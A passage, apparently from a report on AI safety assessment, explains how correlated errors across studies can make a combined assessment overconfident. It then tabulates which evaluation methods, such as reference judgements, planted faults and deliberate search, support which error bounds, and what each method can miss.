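Combining the studies is also difficult because their errors are correlated. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, all ten will be misleading one time in ten billion. If all ten rely on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, they will all be misleading 10% of the time. Studies by AI agents may share a model, its training data and its methods, and the people who review them may share biases too. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that a safety assessment could be badly overconfident even if the uncertainty stated in every study is correct.

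### Which method supports which bound?

Besides the uniform, average and ranking measures, the table includes *tail* bounds, which limit how often the error exceeds a given size. If a method uses a reference judgement, its bound limits how far the estimate is from that judgement. It limits how far the estimate is from true utility only to the extent that the reference is right.

| Method | Bound it can support | What it can miss |
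|---|---|---|
| Repeated and independent ratings | Average, for independent noise only | Any error the raters share |
| Reference judgements of random cases | Average and ranking on ordinary cases; tail, down to a rate of about 3 divided by the number of cases | Rarer errors, and errors the reference shares |
| Reference judgements of selected cases | Average and tail, for that optimiser at that strength | What a stronger or different optimiser would select |
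| Planted faults | Ranking of sound and damaged versions | Kinds of fault that nobody planted |
| Later outcomes | Average and tail, for the options people chose | Rejected options, and harm that appears too late |
| Deliberate search | No upper bound; a success sets a minimum for any uniform bound | Errors the search didn't reach |
| Reference judgements of every option | Uniform | Errors the reference shares, and options added later |
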